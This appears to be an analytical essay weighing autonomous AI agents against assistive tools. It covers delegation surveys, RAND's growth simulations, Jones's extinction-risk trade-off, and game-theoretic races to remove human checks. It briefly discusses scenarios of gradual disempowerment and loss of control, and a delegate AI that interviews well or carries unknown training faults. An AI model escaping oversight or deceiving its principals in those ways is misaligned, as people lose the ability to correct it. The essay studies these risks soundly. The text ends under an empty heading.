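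Anthropic argues that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest 0.1% lasted about 42 minutes or more, while METR had estimated that Opus 4.5 could do tasks of nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures aren't directly comparable, since turn length measures how long Claude runs and METR's estimate measures how long a person would take. METR's estimate is also for 50% success, and a user who has to deal with the failures has good reason to delegate much shorter tasks. Many turns are probably short because the user asked for something small.

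Anthropic's records of how its own staff used Claude are better evidence. From August to December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that people could step in less as the model improved without getting worse results, although Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded.

### What people want to delegate

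Surveys measure what people want from agents, which may differ from what would work best. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated nine of 45 everyday tasks, one from each area of life, on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it).

| Area | Average amount people would delegate |
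|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

People chose "the entire amount" in 15% of their answers and "none" in 16%. Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much they would delegate. People also wanted to delegate more if they expected savings or had used AI for the task before, and less if they worried that automation would make life less fulfilling. Privacy worries made no detectable difference once the researchers had accounted for the other factors. The respondents had all used AI, and 62% viewed it favourably, so the general public would probably delegate less.

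Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and people keep the final say. Some written answers fit this conclusion, such as one from a respondent who wanted an AI to arrange appointments but ask for approval before confirming any. But respondents explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did in only 8.8% of the answers. They asked for help or collaboration in 66% and for the AI to do the task itself in 48%. Respondents may have assumed they would have the final say, but the answers don't show that most people want to approve an agent's work.

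Workers seem to want more control than experts think they need. Wheeler and colleagues cite a study by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary.

These preferences overlap only partly with the formal models. Savings matter in both, and trust probably reflects people's estimates of an agent's reliability and bias, which the models include. But the models don't include the satisfaction of doing something oneself, so a person could accept all their results and still reasonably refuse to delegate. Conversely, Yan and colleagues' supervisor changes her mind as mistakes occur, while Wheeler and colleagues asked people about an imagined agent with no track record.

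People's preferences can also change once they see an agent act. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent for five tasks and rate, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted it to ask before acting. Emailing a professor scored 4.65. Checking which file to submit for a grade scored only 2.40, though the researchers had classed it as the highest-stakes task. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, including one who had told it to send the email. The researchers call this "delegation regret", which people feel when an agent does competent work but goes further than they would have authorised.

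Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people care more about approving actions that are irreversible and visible to others than about approving high-stakes ones. But in the file task, the agent only named a file and never submitted it, so the student could still check it. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so some of the demand for approval may have come from doubts about its quality. The study is too small and narrow to separate these explanations.

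The difference between drafting a message and sending it helps explain why Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were so willing to delegate communication. Someone may be happy for an AI to write her emails and still want to see them before they go out. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an external email, than on drafting one.

Asking for approval only before irreversible actions might not interrupt people very often. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. But Claude classified each action separately, and a series of changes that each look reversible can be very hard to undo as a whole.

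## How much an economy might gain from autonomous AI over assistive AI

A country that allowed only assistive AI would give up some economic growth, just as a person who keeps a veto over an agent gives up some speed. How much growth it would lose depends partly on how far agents can outperform assistive tools.

### Why tools might lose to agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on it. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually leave out the acting step and keep most of the benefit with much less danger.

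The independent researcher Gwern disagrees, arguing in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents, partly on economic grounds. By Amdahl's law, waiting for people limits how fast a system can get, so a high-speed trading firm that kept people in the loop would fall behind its rivals. Customers also want results more than advice, since someone who asks for directions wants to arrive. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the switch to agents, but expects the pressure to switch to continue.

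The second reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find a metal's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, from samples that either melted or didn't. It needs a thousand or more results at random temperatures to get within about a degree, but only ten if it picks each temperature itself, because it can then halve the remaining range every time. Gwern applies the same reasoning to how long a system works on a problem, which examples it trains on and how its designers build it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions missing from the human records.

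Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof has limited practical use because it assumes that an agent learns when not to act, and because agents, as Gwern concedes, can be harder to build and need more computing power to train.

### The intelligence forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that intelligence can be separate from agency. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he notes that he is much weaker than a champion weightlifter, but can lift more than her with a forklift. The forklift has no aims of its own. He sees a language model similarly, because most of the computing power used to train it goes into learning to continue a text. A person can use the model for her own goals, or a developer can turn it into an agent with further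 training or even just a prompt.

Barak accepts that people will build agents, and he expects many of these agents to use the same models. He thinks this makes a world of competing agents more likely than one dominated by a single system.

The AI products of 2026 support parts of both arguments. Companies are selling agents, and many users of Claude Code have chosen to let it work without asking permission, as Gwern would have predicted. Agents also benefit from choosing what to look at. The ones that translated Bun ran tests, read the failures and tried again. A person would have had to do this for a system that could only suggest code.

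But the same Claude models answer questions in a chat window and run agents for many different companies, which fits Barak's picture. His claim about computing power is probably less true than in 2023, because developers have since put much more of it into reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and its developers reward success, though they rarely publish the share. Gwern's expectation that AI-designed networks would beat human-designed ones has less support so far. As far as is publicly known, the leading language models still build on the transformer, which people designed in 2017.

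If Barak is right, a country that allowed only assistive AI could still use most of AI's intelligence. It would also have trouble enforcing the rule, because anyone with access to a capable model could turn it into an agent fairly easily.

### RAND's two worlds

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimates the difference by comparing two extremes. In Tool World, AI helps people but never fully replaces a worker or researcher. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as an average person, and firms can run as many agents as their computers allow.

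Output in Tool World is

*Y* = *K*^α × (*AL*)^(1 − α)

where *K* is physical capital, such as machines and buildings, *L* is the number of human workers, *A* is the level of technology and α is 0.35. In Agent World it is

*Y* = *K*^α × [*A*(*L* + ω*N*)]^(1 − α)

where *N* is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of workers each one can replace, between 1 and 10. With one agent for every worker and ω at 1, output is 57% higher than without agents, even with the same machines and technology. With ω at 10, it is almost five times as high.

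The number of agents depends on computing hardware. Society spends between 0.3% and 10% of output on hardware each year, and its price falls by 15% a year, to about 4% of its 2025 level by 2045. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, each unit of hardware also supports more agents as computing gets cheaper, which roughly represents agents helping to make more agents. By 2045, this effect multiplies the number of agents per unit by about 1.4 at the weakest setting and 26 at the strongest.

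AI also affects how fast technology improves. New ideas depend on research effort, *R*, and become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. With *H* human researchers, effort in Tool World is

*R* = (1 + *p*)*H*

where *p*, the boost from AI tools, is between 0.1 and 0.9. In Agent World it is

*R* = *H* + *qM*

where *M* is the number of AI researchers and *q*, between 1 and 20, is how many human researchers each one is worth. A thousand people with the best tools do the work of 1,900. If they instead had 10,000 AI colleagues, each worth five people, the total would be equivalent to 51,000.

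### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities. Both worlds started from the same economy.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

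Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median simulation. Its average output in 2045 was about 3.6 times Tool World's, although Sytsma also describes it as "three times" and "nearly four times" as large.

A few simulations in which output explodes pull these averages up. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be about 1.65 times the size of Tool World's by 2045. That is still a very large gain, since Tool World would need about 25 more years to reach that level of output.

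Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of the simulations, by an average of only 0.1 points a year. Sytsma attributes these cases to inefficient agents and too little computing power. Another reason may be the way he models research, which is the only area where Agent World can fall behind, because agents can only add to the workforce. He says that researchers use AI tools in both worlds, but his equation for Agent World leaves out the boost from them. Agent World can therefore end up with less research than Tool World when agents are scarce, which seems to be a quirk of the model.

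### What drives the gap

Much of the result follows from how Sytsma defines the two worlds. Agent World can add workers as fast as it can add computers, while Tool World needs people for every job, so human population growth limits how fast its economy can grow. Sytsma therefore calls Tool World's slower growth unsurprising.

Sytsma also assumes that tools raise output only by helping researchers. In his model, an accountant or a nurse with an AI assistant gets no more done than before. Yet to justify his range for researchers, he cites evidence that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% in various occupations. If tools made every worker 30% more productive, Tool World's output would rise by about 19% even without extra capital, compared with 3% in the simulations. Agent World would still be well ahead on average, but by a smaller margin. However, Tool World's extra 0.2 percentage points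 of growth a year is close to what the economist Daron Acemoglu expects from AI over a decade, so Sytsma's figure for tools isn't unusually low.

The most important unknown for agents is how many a given amount of computing can support, followed by how much society invests in computing and how good agents are at research. Sytsma assumes that one agent needs between 100 and 100,000 petaFLOP-days (a petaFLOP-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day). But he also uses an estimate of the brain's computing power that implies a day's work would take only about a quarter of a petaFLOP-day, and he doesn't explain the difference. If agents need much less computing than he assumes, his results understate the gain.

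Other assumptions favour Agent World. It has no energy shortages, no unemployment during the transition, and no accidents, the last because Sytsma assumes that people have made agents safe. He also assumes that agents can replace workers perfectly. Demirer and colleagues estimated that AI-written code was a poor substitute for human effort at later stages of software development. Their estimate is based on an older tool, so it doesn't rule out agents that can do every stage, but an economy that still needed people for some stages would grow more slowly than Agent World.

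Sytsma finds that most of the benefit comes when agents take over almost all research. Where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, growth barely improved. Where they made up at least 90%, Agent World's growth advantage by 2045 was at least 15 points a year, and more than 30 by one of his figures. He suggests that partial adoption might therefore capture only a fraction of the gains. But nobody in the model chooses the share of AI researchers. It is high in simulations with enormous numbers of agents, which also do most of the ordinary work. A government therefore can't infer from this pattern what would happen if it had plenty of capable agents and let them do half of its research.

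The comparison also combines two differences, because Agent World's AI is both more capable and less restricted than Tool World's. A country could have AI that matched human researchers and still require people to approve its plans, but neither world includes that arrangement. The 3.8-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much an economy would lose by requiring human approval.

### What safety would have to be worth

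Sytsma asks how large Tool World's unmodelled benefits, such as safety, must be to offset its lower output. He adds up output through 2045, discounting it by 8% a year, so a dollar in 2045 counts for about 21 cents today. He then calculates how much higher Tool World's output would have to be for a planner to find the two worlds equally good.

| Planner's risk aversion | Value in years of 2025 output | Increase Tool World needs |
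|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (low) | 2.8 | 23% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 18% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 10 (high) | 1.2 | 10% |

A more cautious planner needs less compensation because she gives less weight to the few exceptionally good simulations that account for much of Agent World's advantage. The increases are small compared with a 3.6-fold difference in output because the two economies diverge mostly in later years, which are discounted more heavily. If the faster growth continues after 2045, the required value rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of output.

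Sytsma considers the thresholds through 2045 fairly low. The lowest is about $32 trillion for the United States, and he argues that preventing human extinction could plausibly be worth far more. But a policy usually reduces the chance of a disaster without ruling it out, so its value depends on how much it reduces that chance.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) values a life at about $10 million, a typical US figure. At that value, the deaths of all 340 million or so Americans would be a loss of about $3,400 trillion. Tool World would then meet the $32 trillion threshold if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by about one percentage point. It would need to lower it by about two points to meet the highest threshold through 2045, and by about six if growth continued afterwards. This rough calculation leaves out people in other countries and future generations, so the reductions needed could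 be much smaller.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones compares advanced AI with no AI, whereas Sytsma compares agents with tools, but the trade-off is similar. In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should continue as long as

δ*v* ≤ *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

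If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should use it until people are rich enough for *v* to reach 10. This takes 40 years if each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way is one in three. If wellbeing instead has an upper limit, *v* rises much faster. Under one standard version of this assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society shouldn't start using AI at all, because 2% times the starting *v* of 6 is more than 10%.

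Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at the start or is safe from then on. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. A higher γ means extra consumption loses its value faster.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

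In Jones's model, when wellbeing has a low enough upper limit, even unlimited consumption justifies little more risk than 10% growth does. Longer lives justify much more risk, because they don't lose value as people get richer. The case for agents therefore depends largely on whether medical progress requires them. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Sytsma cites, argues that controllable tools could transform health care. If he is right, longer lives, the model's strongest reason for accepting a large risk, are a much weaker reason for choosing agents over tools.

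Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and they would accept less risk than his table allows. He also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* extends the model to include pauses. Since a correction to its code in August 2025, its results favour a pause in some cases.

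### Gradual adoption

Waiting can also show whether a technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may prove disastrous, and some industries that adopt it won't be able to switch back.

Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous and, if it is, about a 10% chance each year that the disaster strikes. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8%, and after 20 years to about 3%. An industry should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. In the main version of the model, the industries where a disaster would do the least damage switch first, and adoption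 is slow until society is fairly sure that the technology is safe.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement increases the potential damage. Faster improvement also makes the distant future more valuable, so the benefits lost to a short delay are small by comparison. In their model, a larger gap between Agent World and Tool World could therefore strengthen the case for caution.

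Sytsma estimates that if agents could multiply a year sooner, the gain would be worth about 60% of a year's output, or 5% for each month. But his calculation counts all of Agent World's growth from that point on, including growth that would have happened without agents. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would by itself give a figure of about 20%, so the true gain is probably a good deal lower.

The case for going slowly also has a weakness. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. They defend this by arguing that people can recognise many kinds of misuse before adoption is widespread. That may be true of disinformation, but some failures of agents may appear only when firms rely on them for real work. If so, a country that allowed only tools would learn little about whether agents were safe. It would learn more by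 trying agents first in industries where it could easily undo the damage.

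## Who gains when control is given up

Even if autonomous AI makes an economy much larger, most of the gain could go to a few people. One argument is that the party with the least direct control may gain the most. No single author seems to have made this argument in its general form, but it combines three claims that different people have made for different reasons. The first is that a firm or state that removes human checks outpaces one that keeps them. The second is that giving up control works as a commitment, which rivals have to adapt to. The third is that people who own or use AI agents can collect the results without directing the work.

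Evidence for one of these claims doesn't support the others. For example, a shareholder can profit from a company she never thinks about, whether or not it is faster than its rivals.

### The race to remove human checks

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expects individuals, companies and governments that cede more control to AI to win at the expense of those that don't. He is responding to a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who similarly expect that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose their place to those who don't. Both worry that the winners may later lose control of what they handed over. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* gives the reasoning behind these predictions, which is that wherever competence matters, decisions will go to AI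 once it makes them better, faster or more cheaply than people do.

This can leave every competitor worse off. Suppose two insurers each earn $10 million a year, and both have staff approve every payment that an AI recommends. If one insurer drops this check, it makes more wrong payments, which cost it $2 million a year more than it saves on staff. But it also pays claims faster and wins customers, so its profit rises to $13 million while its rival's falls to $6 million. If both drop the check, neither is faster than the other and both bear the cost of the mistakes, so each earns $8 million.

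| An insurer's profit | Rival keeps the check | Rival drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the check | $10 million | $6 million |
| It drops the check | $11 million | $8 million |

Each insurer earns more by dropping the check, whatever the other does. So both drop it and earn $8 million instead of the $10 million they would earn if both kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An insurer that drops the check earns more than its rival only while the rival keeps it.

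Whether the insurers race to drop the check depends on how much the mistakes cost. At $6 million a year, both would keep it. At $3.5 million, neither would want to drop it first, because its profit would fall from $10 million to $9.5 million. But an insurer that expected its rival to drop the check would drop it too, since it would then earn $6.5 million instead of $6 million. Both could therefore drop the check for fear of falling behind, even though neither wanted to.

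The insurers' customers might be happy because they get their money sooner. Outsiders do worse when the mistakes harm them. For example, if two hostile states both let their weapons fire without a person's approval, neither keeps an advantage in speed, and a malfunction on either side could start a war.

Something like this has already happened in hiring. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) reports that job applications have become much easier to send and that many firms say they receive several times as many as before. Each applicant has good reason to use AI tools, but their combined applications have clogged the job market.

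Evidence that firms with fewer checks are displacing the others is still thin. The software company that He and colleagues studied doubled its code output partly by letting AI do more of the review, but more code doesn't necessarily bring more customers. Gwern's example of high-speed trading is a better case because a fraction of a second decides who gets the trade. In most businesses, customers also care about price, quality and trust, and a firm with careful checks may be able to charge for them.

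### The rising cost of staying independent

People can also lose by staying independent when others use AI to coordinate. In *MAD Chairs*, Santos-Lang and Homan (2025) study a repeated game in which players choose chairs simultaneously. There are more players than chairs, and a player wins a round by picking a chair that nobody else picks. *Journalism about game theory could advance AI safety quickly* compares the game to choosing among lifeboats with one seat each, and describes an experiment in which five people chose among four buttons, so at most three could win a round.

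If all five players choose at random, each wins about 32% of the time. If they coordinate so that three win every round and everyone takes turns, each wins 60% of the time. In Santos-Lang and Homan's turn-taking strategy, players track who owes favours to whom. They reserve chairs for those owed the most, and those who owe the most share the last chair and lose. The opposite strategy, which Santos-Lang and Homan call "caste", reserves chairs for the same winners every time. Either strategy can last once everyone follows it, because the players due to win would lose if they broke the pattern, and the others would lose that round anyway.

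A later study, still under review when its findings appeared, used computer tournaments of similar games to test the effect of more players following an AI's advice on taking turns. The advice made the division of resources fairer and more efficient. But players who kept choosing for themselves did worse as others took the advice, and their disadvantage grew at an increasing rate. Those who took the advice also did better when everyone took it, which gave them a financial reason to want independent choice banned. The study attributes people's failure to take turns without AI to the difficulty of tracking favours across a whole population.

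People who keep making their own choices can lose out when others delegate theirs to an AI. Suppose three players each choose one of two chairs, and a player wins by being alone in a chair. If everyone chooses at random, each wins a quarter of the time. If two of them follow an AI that always sends them to different chairs, those two each win half the time, and the third never wins because she always shares a chair. If she joined them and they all took turns, each would win a third of the time. She therefore has a strong reason to join, but the other two do better if they keep her out.

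Santos-Lang and Homan call one form of this exclusion "gaslighting", in which a group treats a capable player as if she couldn't learn the rules. They argue that it backfires when there are enough players. By their formula, gaslighting with four chairs gives a higher win rate than turn-taking for a group of five (75% against 60%) but a lower one for a group of seven (25% against 43%).

These games are a better argument for coordination than for handing decisions to AI. All the chairs are equally good, so an adviser doesn't need to know what a player wants, whereas someone choosing a career cares which one she gets. People can also coordinate without AI. Five colleagues who share three parking spaces can draw up a rota, and Santos-Lang and Homan discuss a government that would set one. AI's advantage is probably greatest in large, changing groups, such as drivers on a busy road, where nobody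 could keep track of turns by hand.

### Giving up control as a commitment

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that giving up control can be an advantage for reasons unrelated to speed or skill, because "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. If the buyer announces that he won't go above $16,000, she has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept it. The buyer gets the house for $4,000 less than he was willing to pay because he made his own options worse.

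A buyer can gain by delegating a negotiation to an agent with limited authority. Suppose a board of directors authorises its agent to pay up to $16,000 and can't meet again for months. The seller gains nothing by arguing with the agent, because the agent has no power to agree to a higher price. An AI purchasing agent with a fixed limit could do the same job, as long as nobody could raise the limit during the negotiation.

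A person on the loop therefore weakens the commitment. If the seller knows that the agent can request a manager's permission to pay more, she can hold out until it does. This arrangement is the safest for the buyer in other respects, but it makes his limit the least believable.

Schelling also described how the tactic can fail. If the seller doesn't know about the limit, the buyer gives up flexibility for nothing. The seller may also pay the third party to cancel the bet. Or she may already have bound herself to accept no less than $19,000, and then there is no sale, although both would have preferred one.

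#### Two firms and a sales bonus

In the 1980s, several economists applied this idea to companies, including John Vickers in 1985 and Fershtman and Judd in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). They found that an owner who cares only about profit can earn more by hiring a manager who cares about something else. *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, by Fanti, Gori and Sodini, describes the manager in Vickers' model as maximising profit plus a bonus for each unit sold.

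Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Each firm chooses its output without seeing the other's. If the rival makes *q* units, a firm maximizes its profit by making (12 − *q*)/2. When both follow this rule, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

Now one owner hands the decision to a manager and gives him a bonus of 3 per unit. The manager treats each unit as worth 3 more than its price, so his best output is (15 − *q*)/2. The rival knows about the bonus and expects him to produce more, so it produces less. The manager ends up producing six units and the rival three, and the price falls to 3. The owner who gave up control earns 18, twice the rival's 9.

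If both owners delegate, the best bonus for each is 2.4. Both managers then produce too much, and both owners earn less than they did at the start.

| | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither delegates | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| One delegates | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both delegate | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

These profits leave out the managers' pay, because an owner can offset the bonus with a lower salary. Refusing to delegate doesn't help, since an owner whose rival offers a bonus of 2.4 would earn only 10.24 by simply maximizing profit. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma like the insurers', but their customers pay 40% less than before.

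Fershtman and Judd used a bonus for revenue instead of units sold. A revenue bonus would have no effect in this example, because revenue equals profit when production is free. They found the same pattern when firms have production costs. If the two firms' costs are equal, delegation by both reduces profits by 28%, as it does here.

The result reverses when firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price. An owner then wants a manager who keeps prices high, because the rival will respond by raising its own. Fershtman and Judd found that both owners gain from delegating in this case, at their customers' expense.

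#### Would an AI agent be a credible commitment?

When only one owner delegates, she has to resist taking control back. Once the rival has cut its output to three units, the manager's six are too many, and the owner would earn 20.25 instead of 18 by reducing them to 4.5. But the rival wouldn't have cut back so far if it thought she could do this, so her advantage depends on being unable to correct a decision that looks like a mistake.

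Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows the other's contract, arguing that firms rarely change such contracts, so rivals would learn about them over time. An AI agent's instructions are normally private, and its owner can rewrite them quickly. By default, an AI agent is therefore probably a worse commitment than a human manager with a three-year contract. A company could strengthen the commitment by publishing the agent's code and letting only an outside body change it, but few companies would want to lose the ability to fix their own software.

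A rival can also refuse to adapt. If its owner orders the manager to make four units whatever happens, the other firm can do no better than make four units too. Fershtman and Judd note that such fixed orders are unattractive when demand is uncertain, because the manager can't respond to what he learns.

The manager's own interests can also change the result. Fanti and colleagues found that when managers bargain over their bonuses, owners may do better not to delegate at all. With an AI agent, the company that supplies it may well bargain over its share instead.

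### Collecting results without directing the work

Shareholders routinely earn money from work they don't direct. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar gain for ordinary users of AI agents. They argue that people want the outcome and get no pleasure from watching an agent compile price lists for gas grills. An agent could examine thousands of options and give someone who buys a home once a decade the negotiating experience of someone who does it every day.

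They don't claim that the least involved user gains the most. In their account, users need an agent that is capable, knows what they want and acts on it faithfully. Knowing what the user wants is easier for some tasks than others. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so she can hand over nearly everything. A buyer may care about natural light and nearby parks without having put this into words, so she could lose a lot by staying away until the agent has chosen.

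#### Who gains from autonomous and non-autonomous AI

How the gains are divided also depends on what the AI can do alone. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models an economy in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable ones. Autonomous AI can do either job, but non-autonomous AI can only help a human worker. In the model, autonomous AI leads to higher total output but mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while non-autonomous AI benefits the least knowledgeable.

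As a simplified example, suppose everyone faces one problem a day, a solved problem is worth $100, and helping someone else solve one takes a quarter of a day. An AI can solve 70% of the problems, and there is more computing power than people can use. A novice who can solve 40% of the problems earns $40 a day on average by herself.

If the AI can only help people, spare computing power has no other use and competition drives its price to zero. The novice gets free help and earns $70. If the AI can work alone, it could earn $70 a day without her, so its owner charges her that rate. She needs help on 60% of days, for a quarter of a day each time, so she pays about $10 a day on average and keeps about $60. This is still more than she would earn working alone, but she may have earned more before, when human experts needed workers like her.

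An expert who can solve 90% of the problems earns $90 a day working alone. With autonomous AI, she can have agents do the routine work and bring her the problems they can't solve. Each agent takes up less than a tenth of her time, so she can support about 13 of them. Her help raises each agent's output from $70 to $90 a day, which brings her about $267 a day. If the AI can't work alone, she has to hire people to do the routine work. The AI already helps them for free, so she must pay them more.

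The expert in this example has delegated a lot, but she still spends all day on the hardest decisions. The AI's owner, who does nothing and collects $70 for each day of computing, has less control. If the AI improved until it could solve 95% of the problems, the expert would have nothing to add, and the owner would collect $95. The argument that those with the least control gain the most therefore applies better to owners than to users, and increasingly so as AI improves.

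#### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that when AI makes workers more productive but they are still needed, they can insist on a share of what it produces. When AI replaces them, they lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. He calls this a trap because people without that power can't easily change the outcome.

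Suppose an accountant and her firm together produce $100,000 a year, the firm could produce $40,000 without her, and she has no other offer. If they split the extra $60,000 equally, she gets $30,000. A tool that raises their joint output to $150,000 but is useless without her raises her share to $55,000. If an AI instead lets the firm produce $90,000 by itself, their joint output is still $100,000, but she has little bargaining power because she adds only $10,000, and she gets $5,000.

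Brynjolfsson accepts that automation can be very productive, but he argues that engineers, executives and governments all have too much incentive to replace people instead of augmenting them, partly because the United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. His distinction between replacing and augmenting people is less clear for skilled workers. A tool that helps novices do an expert's job augments the novices, but it may weaken the expert's bargaining position without directly replacing anyone.

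### When giving up control pays

The principal gains only if the delegate serves her interests. AI Impacts quotes an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire someone to run it. He has no adult allies, so he can't tell an honest candidate from one who is merely good at interviews. He has almost no direct control, and whether he ends up rich depends on whom he hires.

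A delegate can be useful without sharing the principal's exact goal. The manager with the sales bonus helps the owner because he wants to sell more than she would. But she chose that difference and knew its size, whereas a fault in an AI agent's training may be unknown to everyone. An owner who can't take control back gains a bargaining advantage if the delegate is good, but this commitment also makes such a fault more dangerous because she can't step in to correct it.

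To gain from delegating, the principal also has to keep the result. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen believes that people will own all AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will deliberately let their systems act on their own, because those who don't will lose to those who do. AI Impacts counters such fears by arguing that people generally haven't lost power by having software far better than themselves. This is true of navigation apps and chess programs, but they don't sign contracts or manage money.

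Many users don't own their agents. If an agent could earn just as much without its user, its supplier can charge nearly everything the agent earns, as the AI's owner does in the example based on Ide and Talamàs. A user who hands over all the work and owns neither the agent nor anything else it needs is in a similar position to the accountant after her firm automates.

Finally, delegating gives a firm an advantage only while few of its competitors do the same. With ten firms in the market described above instead of two, each earns 1.19 if none delegates and 0.14 if all do. A firm that delegates alone, with the best possible bonus, earns 3.6. Having many rivals makes it more tempting to delegate first, but every firm ends up poorer when the others follow. Fershtman and Judd found that the bonuses shrink towards zero as the number of firms becomes very large, but by then competition has removed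 most of the profit.

Profits can survive even when every firm in an industry delegates its strategy to AI. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models an industry in which each firm lets an AI choose its business model. Each AI tries to maximise its firm's value and learns only from the strategies it uses. Its predictions about those strategies eventually become almost perfect, but it may never discover that an untried one would have been better. For example, a restaurant chain's AI that wrongly expected home delivery to lose money would never try it and never find out. Profits can remain high because the firms may settle into different niches with no reason to copy one another.

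New business models become rare in such an industry long before the AIs have tried every option. A manager could restart the search by adding an idea her AI had never considered. But if profits are already good, she has little reason to risk them and may leave the AI in charge, even though she could still overrule it.

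## Whether people or AI systems should lead research

An AI that sets a firm's strategy may never get data on what an untried option would have earned. This weakness should matter even more in research, which consists largely of trying things whose results nobody knows. Research also involves both results that software can score and judgements on which experts disagree, so it is a good test of which kinds of work people can hand over to AI.

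### Who leads each stage

A research project has five stages: choosing the question, designing the study, carrying it out, checking it, and deciding whether the result counts. Checking means confirming that the analysis does what its authors claim. A result counts when people accept it as new, sound and important enough to publish or act on. An analysis with no mistakes can still fail at this last stage because it doesn't answer the question.

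AI companies use their own agents heavily, and in AI research the work currently divides roughly like this:

| Stage | Who usually leads | What the other side does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | AI surveys earlier work and suggests directions |
| Designing the study | People, unless a score defines success | AI proposes hypotheses and methods |
| Carrying it out | AI agents | People correct and redirect them, especially on long tasks |
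| Checking it | Software where it can score the result, otherwise people | AI reviewers point out problems |
| Deciding that it counts | People | AI drafts the case for the result |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

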